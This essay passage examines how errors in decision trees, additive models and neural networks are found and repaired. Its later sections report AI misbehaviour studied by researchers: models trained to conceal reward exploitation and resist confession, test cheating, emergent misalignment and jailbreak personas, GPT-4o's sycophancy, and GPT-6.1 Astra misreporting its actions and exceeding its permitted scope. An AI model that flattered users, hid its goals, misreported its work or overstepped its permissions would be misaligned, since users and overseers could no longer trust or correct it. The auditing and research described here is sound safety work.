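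Names such as "animal" are also guesses. Wan and colleagues named each node after the most specific category that covers all the classes below it. They tested some of these names on photographs of unfamiliar classes. A node meant to separate animals from vehicles was right about 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the original network's answers. The grouping may depend on something else, such as the background, since both fish and boats appear in water.

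In a user study, participants saw explanations for three images and tried to identify the one the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's decisions and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the tree's explanations helped only a little, and people did worse than chance with the maps. Wan and colleagues describe the tree's result as nearly three times better, but they are comparing it with a score below chance. One reason for the tree's low score is that the researchers hid its final decision, where about 37% of its errors occur.

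In another study, participants classified very blurred photographs with help from both models. They agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the original network in 28%, although each model was right on 30% of the images. The researchers interpret this as improved trust. Since the tree was no more reliable than the network, the result could equally be evidence that a sequence of plausible categories makes people too trusting.

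### Converting a ReLU network into a tree

We can also convert a ReLU network into a tree that gives exactly the same output on every input. Each unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. The tree tests whether each unit's sum is positive and stores the resulting formula at each leaf.

The tree for the two-unit version of the loan network, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{missed} - \text{guarantor}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{debt} - \text{guarantor})$, has two levels of tests and four leaves.

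| Is missed − guarantor positive? | Is debt − guarantor positive? | Formula at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | $h = 0$ |
| yes | no | $h = \text{missed} - \text{guarantor}$ |
| no | yes | $h = \text{debt} - \text{guarantor}$ |
| yes | yes | $h = \text{missed} + \text{debt} - 2 \times \text{guarantor}$ |

In a deeper network, the sum that reaches a later unit depends on which earlier units are active, so each branch needs its own version of the later tests. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for building one. A network with $n$ units becomes a tree of depth $n$, with one path for each pattern of active and inactive units (*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*,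 2023).

There can be up to $2^n$ patterns, though many may be impossible, especially with few inputs. With two inputs, for example, the 100 units of a single layer define 100 lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 5,051 regions. With 100 inputs, all $2^{100}$ patterns can occur. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) use this growth to train a special kind of network in which $M$ units represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, which is possible because the branches share weights.

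The conversion doesn't make a large network readable. For 28 by 28 pixel images, every test in the first layer and every leaf formula is a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels. Following one image down the tree takes about the same arithmetic as running the network. Unlike an ordinary tree's tests, these contain the network's original weights, which are no easier to interpret than before. An exact tree could still help a computer check a small network with few inputs.

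### Approximating a tree with a network

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies the opposite problem, which is how well a ReLU network with one hidden layer can reproduce a tree. A tree's output jumps at each threshold, while a ReLU network's output is continuous.

Suppose a tree outputs 1 for incomes above 30,000 and 0 otherwise. With income $x$ in thousands, a network can approximate the jump by a ramp of width $\epsilon$:

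$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 30) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 30 - \epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

The slope rises by $1/\epsilon$ at the start of the ramp and falls by the same amount at the end, a total change of $2/\epsilon$. This is 2 for a ramp of width 1 and 200 for a ramp of width 0.01. Kumar measures complexity with *Radon total variation*, which equals this total change for the ramp and generalizes it to functions of many inputs. Radon total variation is infinite for an exact tree, so a network of limited complexity can't match the tree's output as closely as we like. To get closer and closer, the network would need more layers or ever larger weights.

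Smoothing a tree by replacing its test with a ramp gives finite complexity when there is only one input. But when a tree tests two or more inputs, replacing each test with a ramp or an S-shaped curve generally leaves the complexity infinite. Blurring the tree's whole output makes the complexity finite, though Kumar's upper bound then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Matching only the tree's decisions is much easier. For a tree that accepts everyone inside a box, such as a range of incomes and ages, Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 inside the box and is lower everywhere outside. The score has finite complexity, and accepting only people who score 1 reproduces the tree's decisions exactly. In practice, a small error in the score can change a decision, since people just outside the box score very close to 1.

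Kumar also trained networks to recognise a box in five dimensions. As the number of units rose from 8 to 256, half the sum of the squared weights, a simple estimate of complexity, rose from 24.1 to 374.8. Choosing a better cutoff could make the decisions considerably more accurate without changing the network.

For numeric inputs, the theorem shows why high agreement between a tree and a network is weak evidence that they work alike. The tree has a definite boundary at an income of 30,000, while the network's score may change gradually with income and just happen to cross the cutoff there. Moving the cutoff would then shift the boundary for income and for every other input that contributes to the score. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks or the original loan rule, where every input is 0 or 1 and a network can change gradually between those values.

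## From an observed error to a revision in a structured model

Correcting a mistake in a model takes five steps, which together make up a *revision loop*:

1. Observe that the model gives a wrong output.
2. Locate the part of the model that produced it.
3. Find out why that part is wrong.
4. Change it.
5. Check what else the change affected.

### Repairing the loan tree

Suppose the lender finds that applicants with a guarantor and high debt often default. The loan tree approves everyone with a guarantor at leaf 1, so the error lies in that leaf. The lender replaces the leaf with a test for debt that refuses those with high debt.

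| Leaf | Tests on the path | Cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | guarantor, low debt | 2 | approve | approve |
| 1b | guarantor, high debt | 2 | approve | **refuse** |
| 2 | no guarantor, missed payment | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | no guarantor, no missed payment, high debt | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | no guarantor, no missed payment, low debt | 1 | approve | approve |

This edit changes two of the eight decisions, and we can prove without running the tree that the other six stay the same. Only applicants with a guarantor reach the new test, and those with low debt still get the loan. Everyone else reaches the same leaf as before. The proof would be just as short for a tree with thousands of leaves, because the edit changes only one leaf.

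Some repairs affect more of the tree. If the lender had set the threshold for "high debt" too low, correcting it would move applicants between leaves 3 and 4 and between leaves 1a and 1b. The repaired tree tests for debt in two places, so someone could correct one threshold and forget the other. In the earlier tree for ten pairs of facts, the tests for the last pair appear in 512 places, and a developer would have to correct all of them.

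### Why the guarantees failed

The tree doesn't help with the third step, because it contains nothing about why people default. If guarantors can't cover large debts, the new test is a sensible correction. If clerks were recording guarantors before anyone had signed, the lender should correct its records instead, since the new test would refuse applicants with real guarantees. If all the defaults came from applicants who had also missed a payment, the new leaf wrongly refuses applicants who hadn't.

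The lender also can't see its mistaken refusals the way it sees mistaken approvals through defaults, because applicants who are refused have no chance to repay. After the repair, it stops collecting evidence on whether applicants with a guarantor and high debt would repay. It can find out whether the repair was right only by approving some of them anyway.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

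Researchers on a medical project in the mid-1990s ran into a similar problem. They trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But another program in the project learned explicit rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

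The rule described the data correctly, since pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to cause this difference. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. If hospitals had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, they might have sent these patients home without the care that kept their risk low.

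The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma column, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single coefficient.

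About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pairwise terms on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It scored 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Its graph for asthma had the same pattern. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, but wanted to investigate before changing either graph.

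Another graph showed that predicted risk hardly varied for heart rates between 40 and 120. When they looked at the data, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The records contained a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or had not been measured.

### Finding the same pattern in a network

In a neural network, the effect of asthma depends on many weights and on which units are active, so asthma may lower the predicted risk for one patient and raise it for another. Developers therefore have no single coefficient or graph to inspect and set to zero.

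They can still test the network directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, for example by switching asthma on and off in each patient's record and comparing the predictions. This takes little work with 46 named inputs, and it would probably have exposed the asthma pattern. The pneumonia case is therefore weaker evidence against networks than it first appears.

The main advantage of the additive model is that its 56 graphs show everything it computes. In a network, switching inputs one at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three.

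A readable model trained on the same data as a neural network can suggest what to test in the network, but it may miss some patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, notes that the 1990s rule learner found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The speaker believes the old network had also learned those patterns, which is a reasonable inference from the data but not a finding about the network itself.

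Large additive models lose much of this advantage. Caruana and colleagues also trained one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Because it had more than 4,000 terms, they didn't try to examine the whole model and instead discussed three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Reading 4,000 graphs at one minute each would take about 67 hours.

### Choosing a correction

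After finding the asthma pattern, the researchers still had to decide how to correct it. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it treats asthma as irrelevant, which probably still underestimates the risk for asthmatic patients who don't go to hospital. Redrawing it requires a number that nobody can work out from the records, because so many of the asthmatic patients received intensive care. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) says that collecting the correct data would be unethical. That would mean withholding treatment from people who need it.

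The right correction also depends on what the model is for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthmatic patients who get that care do die less often. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

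Test accuracy alone can't show whether correcting the asthma term was right. The test data come from the same hospitals as the training data, so the asthmatic patients in them also received intensive care. A model with the corrected term may therefore predict their outcomes less accurately than the original and still be safer to use.

Deleting a term also affects more people than changing a leaf. Caruana and colleagues shift each graph so that its average over the training patients is zero. Suppose 10% of these patients have asthma and the asthma term gives them a score of −0.45. Everyone else then gets 0.05. Deleting the term raises asthmatic patients' scores by 0.45 and lowers everyone else's by 0.05, so every score changes, though by an amount that is easy to calculate.

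### Editing curves by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models. It displays one curve at a time. Users can select part of the curve and move it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or set it to zero. They can also make it only rise or only fall, with as little change as possible. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone, for people in the selected range, or for a group such as women. It also shows how the people affected differ from the rest, and it records every edit so users can undo it.

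Two physicians on the team used it to revise medical models. In the pneumonia model, the team set the asthma effect to zero. They called this a conservative edit, since asthma arguably ought to raise the predicted risk. The predicted risk also fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. Very few patients were that old, so the team applied the risk for slightly younger patients to them as well. This edit affected 28 patients in the sample, a disproportionate number of them women, and created two new false alarms.

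The other model predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk fell when blood pressure was extremely low. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had such low readings, which were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the predicted risk anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the greater danger in screening for prostate cancer, so a similar curve there might need a different edit.

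The team also used medical knowledge to revise the model. Its predicted risk of sepsis dipped implausibly in places as children's breathing rates rose above normal. A straight line would have removed the dips, but also a flat stretch where many children have mild lung conditions and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The team instead required that the curve never fall, which kept most of the flat stretch.

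Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there. The paper reports no results for patients, so these edits are evidence that physicians can change a model to match their judgement, but not that the changes improve care.

The researchers also watched seven data scientists edit a model that predicted whether people would repay loans. All seven had built additive models at work and had come across patterns there that made no sense to them. Some had to remove such patterns because lenders must give applicants reasons for a refusal. They had usually done this by dropping inputs or retraining with different settings.

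One of the suggested tasks was to raise the score for applicants with very little debt. In the model, the score for repaying a loan rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level, and then fell from 8% onwards. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. But they disagreed about what to do:

- Two raised the score for low debt to match the level part of the curve. One argued that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, already covered experience with credit. The other said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt."
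- One was uncomfortable with raising the score and would have asked finance experts first.
- One kept the rise and smoothed out small bumps that he or she attributed to overfitting.

The disagreement was partly about which applicants the lender ought to favour. Better interpretability would not have settled it, because they were all looking at the same curve and mostly agreed about why it had that shape. Another participant thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. One of those who had raised the score also worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted. GAM Changer's record of edits lets an auditor see such changes, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent harmful ones.

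### Whether people notice large mistakes

The physicians and data scientists were looking for faults, but people who use a model in their daily work have to notice bad predictions while doing something else. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether seeing inside a model helps people notice such predictions.

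Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model also used either two or eight inputs. Everyone saw the same details and prediction for each flat, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers compared how far people deviated from this prediction.

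| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual flats | People corrected the mistake less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

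In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, a warning about the rooms removed the difference, which supports this explanation. In the third experiment, people had already studied each flat by themselves, which may have had the same effect. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates first, and hiding the coefficients until they ask for them.

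These results are good evidence that a readable model doesn't automatically help people catch its mistakes. They cover only one linear model and participants with no special training, who didn't have to repair anything. The researchers found the fault by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the unusual flats. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Readable coefficients therefore helped the researchers locate the fault, even though they made it harder for the participants to notice a bad prediction.

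### Retraining after a repair

Organizations often retrain their models as new data arrive, and retraining can undo a repair or make it harder to check. Suppose the lender adds the defaults to its data and grows a new loan tree, with the two repaired cases now labelled as refusals. Debt becomes the best first test, with an average Gini impurity of 0.19, compared with 0.44 for either of the other two. The new tree refuses everyone with high debt, then tests the remaining applicants for a guarantor and a missed payment.

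This tree makes the same eight decisions as the repaired one with three tests instead of four. But every applicant follows a different path, as often happens when small changes in data reshape a tree, so the lender can no longer look at one leaf to prove that the other six decisions are unchanged. A computer can still check this by comparing each leaf of the old tree with each leaf of the new one, which takes only about six million comparisons even for two trees as large as the earlier letter tree. However, people who knew the old tree have to learn the new one.

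Retraining an additive model can bring back the original fault. If hospitals keep giving asthmatic patients intensive care, a model trained on new records will learn again that asthma lowers risk. A developer could delete the asthma column before retraining, but Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input changes the graphs of any inputs correlated with it.

Wheezing, which is also in the pneumonia records, could replace asthma in this way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma and that 80 of them wheeze, along with 20 of the other 900. Asthma lowers the risk score by 0.5, and wheezing has no effect of its own. Without the asthma column, the average effect is −0.40 among patients who wheeze and about −0.01 among the rest. A model fitted to these averages would lower the score by 0.39 for wheezing. Most of the fault would remain, now attached to wheezing, and it would also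 affect patients who wheeze but don't have asthma.

Setting the asthma graph to zero and leaving the other graphs unchanged avoids this. But if the original training split the effect between asthma and wheezing, part of it would remain in the wheezing graph. Developers therefore need to check correlated inputs after either kind of repair.

### Maintaining thousands of explicit rules

People have also had trouble revising large sets of rules that they wrote themselves. From January 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) regularly used a program called R1, later renamed XCON, to work out which components a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together (McDermott, 1981, *R1*). *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed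 satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it.

Maintenance was the most serious drawback of R1's rules, according to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993). No one person could keep track of everything the program had to cover, so DEC divided the rules into modules and had its maintainers specialise.

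People can read a rule without knowing its purpose. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attribute the difficulty of changing large rule systems partly to rules with poorly specified functions. Rules may also depend on one another. Suppose one of the lender's rules labels applicants with high debt as "risky", and other rules use this label to decide on loans and set credit card limits. Changing the first rule to correct a loan decision will also change the card limits. With thousands of rules, finding every such connection is much harder than checking one leaf of a tree.

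XCON's history counts against the idea that a model stays easy to revise as long as each of its parts is readable. It isn't evidence that a neural network would have been easier to maintain. Many of the changes to XCON were necessary because DEC's products kept changing, and a network would have needed retraining for the same reason.

Wright and colleagues tried to make revision easier in their own program, which configured telephone equipment for AT&T. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They wrote the program's product knowledge in a language that automatically detects contradictions, and product experts helped them review it. They report that this made the program easier to maintain. The experts' reviews remained necessary because the automatic checks can't detect a description that is wrong about the equipment but consistent with all the others.

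## From an observed error to a revision in a neural network

The revision loop has the same five steps for a network as for a tree. Suppose the lender makes the same correction as before, refusing applicants with high debt even if they have a guarantor. In the tree, we made this correction by adding one test at one leaf, but the network with mixed units has no leaves, so we have to look for which weights to change.

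### Repairing the mixed loan network

The network computes

$$r_1' = \text{missed} + \text{debt} + \text{guarantor}, \qquad r_2' = \text{missed} + \text{debt} - \text{guarantor}$$

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5\,r_1' + 1.5\,r_2')$$

and the lender refuses anyone whose $h$ is at least 0.5. Under the new policy the network makes two mistakes, both on applicants with high debt and a guarantor, for whom $h$ is 0. The weight of −0.5 keeps $h$ low, so we might try changing it to 0.5.

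| Missed payment | High debt | Guarantor | Right decision | Original $h$ | $h$ with 0.5 instead of −0.5 | $h$ with debt weights tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | refuse | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | refuse | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | approve | 0 | **1** | 0 |
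| yes | yes | no | refuse | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| yes | yes | yes | refuse | **0** | 3 | 2 |

The edit corrects both mistakes, but the lender now also refuses the applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a guarantor, who should get the loan. The middle units have activations of 2 and 0 for this applicant and also for the one with a clean record, high debt and a guarantor, who should be refused. The later weights receive the same two numbers for both applicants, so no change to those weights can make the network approve one and refuse the other.

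The repair has to be made earlier, in the weights into the middle layer, because debt still has its own weights there. Over both paths together, high debt adds only one point and a guarantor subtracts two, so high debt has to count for more. Tripling both debt weights makes high debt add three points, and all eight decisions are then right. Tripling only the weight into $r_2'$ would also work. Tripling only the weight into $r_1'$ would make debt's effects along the two paths cancel, so debt would no longer affect any decision.

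Retraining the network from scratch on all eight cases, including the two corrected ones, could produce an equally good repair without anyone reading the weights. But if the new data contained only the two corrected cases, a network that refused everyone would fit them perfectly. The example shows how correcting one mistake can cause another, but not how often this happens in large networks.

### Causes that nobody suspects

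We knew which input the loan network was handling wrongly, but developers often have to find this out first, especially when a network has learned a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data unrelated to the task. For example, an image network might recognise an animal by the blurred background in most photographs of it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. They built partly artificial datasets with known artefacts and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: attribution scores, measures of how strongly a model responds to a named concept, and rankings of the training examples most relevant to a prediction.

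All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a background blur. Attribution scores also produced false positives for artefacts that the model didn't rely on. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanations differently and argues that some may be effective at this task.

Someone who already suspects that the network relies on blur can blur some photographs and see whether the predictions change. An explanation method would be most useful to someone who doesn't suspect it, but Adebayo and colleagues found the methods unreliable in that situation.

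### Tracing an error to the training data

*Training data attribution* looks for the cause in the examples that the network learned from. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the network without it, but nobody can do this for millions of examples. *Influence functions* estimate the result instead. If we remove example $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples, the weights $\theta$ shift by approximately

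$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a particular test case gives the estimated effect on that case.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the default rate among ten past borrowers. Two of them defaulted, so the parameter is 0.2. With half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is 1 and the gradient for a borrower who defaulted is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. The formula therefore predicts that removing this borrower will lower the parameter by 0.08, to 0.12. The exact value is one default among nine borrowers, or about 0.11.

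The estimate is much harder to make for a network. With a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers actually remove or reweight a language model's training examples. It also describes a 2026 method by Rosser and colleagues that alters influential examples to change a model's behaviour. The method worked reliably only on image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training.

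Influence scores can still help a developer decide which training examples to read first. The developer has to change those examples and retrain the network to find out whether they caused the error.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers can train a fault into a model to test whether people can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

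Anthropic has also used AI agents as auditors, because human teams are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of parallel conversations with each test model found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools such agents can use. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

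The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the chat format. The tool needs no access to the audited model's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations did worse, and their results depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the hidden behaviour. On average, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they did in some cases. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder,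 whose active features included some about regulation. With the best prompting tools, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16.

Part of the difficulty was interpreting the evidence. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating. A more capable agent might have used the clue better, so these results are stronger evidence about current tools than about what a network's activations could reveal in principle. The implanted behaviours may also have been easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces.

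### From a behaviour to an internal feature

Some researchers have traced a fault further into the network. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reports that one sparse autoencoder feature steered the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other. The feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks meant to give the assistant a different character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

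In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering individual features made normal models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rate of such responses. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

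This work covers more of the revision loop than most interpretability research, since it connects a behaviour to a feature and the feature to training data. The steering results are good evidence that the features control the behaviour. The evidence connecting the features to training data is weaker, because finding stories that match a feature doesn't show that a model trained without those stories would lack it. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, since it acts on activations while the model runs.

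### Changing the weights

Retraining a large language model from scratch after every mistake would cost far too much. Developers usually fine-tune it instead, by continuing to train the existing weights on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to know where the fault is, but it can change any weight that isn't held fixed. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of the possible side effects.

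Developers can also edit chosen weights directly. Meng and colleagues' ROME (rank-one model editing) changes one weight matrix to replace a fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands. It treats the matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The activations $k$ that represent the landmark serve as the key, and the output $Wk$ is the stored value. To store a new value $v$, ROME sets

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

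where $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text. With the new matrix, the key $k$ gives exactly $v$. For another key $k_2$, the output changes by $v - Wk$ multiplied by

$$\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

so the edit leaves the other fact alone only if this number is zero. The matrix $C$ reduces the average change over ordinary text. A later method, MEMIT, spreads its edits over several layers so that it can replace many facts at once.

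Our failed repair of the loan network is an edit of this kind. The applicant with a clean record, high debt and a guarantor has the key (2, 0), which gives −1 before the ReLU. If we want 1 instead and leave out $C$ for simplicity, the formula adds (1, 0) to the later weights of (−0.5, 1.5), which changes the −0.5 to 0.5. The applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a guarantor has the same key, so the edit changes that decision too.

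Meng and colleagues chose where to edit with *causal tracing*. They disrupted the activations for the subject of a sentence, restored them at one layer at a time, and looked for the layers that brought back the right answer. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that where causal tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would work best.

Many researchers had supported their claims about location by editing the part they had identified and checking that the behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues object that this test alone doesn't show whether editing that part is necessary or the best option, or whether edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines what we can infer about location from a successful edit. In the loan network we can infer little, since we can fix the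 mistakes by changing one debt weight or both. A developer who stopped after the first successful repair might wrongly conclude that the fault had been in that one weight.

Direct editing also doesn't guarantee smaller side effects than fine-tuning. In the emoticon experiment, fine-tuning with enough examples disturbed the model's other predictions less than the manual edit did.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

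If nobody can read a network's weights, its developers might learn less from its mistakes than from a tree's. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

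OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably strengthened the effect, because they can favour agreeable answers.

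OpenAI's tests before the release and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

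This case only partly supports the claim about opacity. With an additive model, someone could have noticed from the graphs that agreeing with the user raised an answer's score. Nobody can read GPT-4o this way, so finding the fault before release depended on someone deciding to test for it. But OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had received a warning from its testers. It attributes the failure to missing tests and to its decision to overrule that warning, and a more readable model would not necessarily have changed either.

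OpenAI ended the harm within days by going back to older weights. It could do this because a good version already existed, and nobody had to find the fault in the new one.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI found in internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because of these results.

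According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name publicly. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

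OpenAI said it would investigate the decline but did not announce a cause. The company had therefore completed the first step of the revision loop without publicly reporting the second or third. Opacity may have made the cause harder to find, but nothing OpenAI disclosed shows that it did. The difficulty Jain described could remain even in a readable model, because developers would still have to decide how persistent an agent should be.

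### Repairs by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the main evidence against the claim that neural networks are too opaque to correct effectively. The researchers tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open language models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak by fine-tuning.

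For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues ran five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

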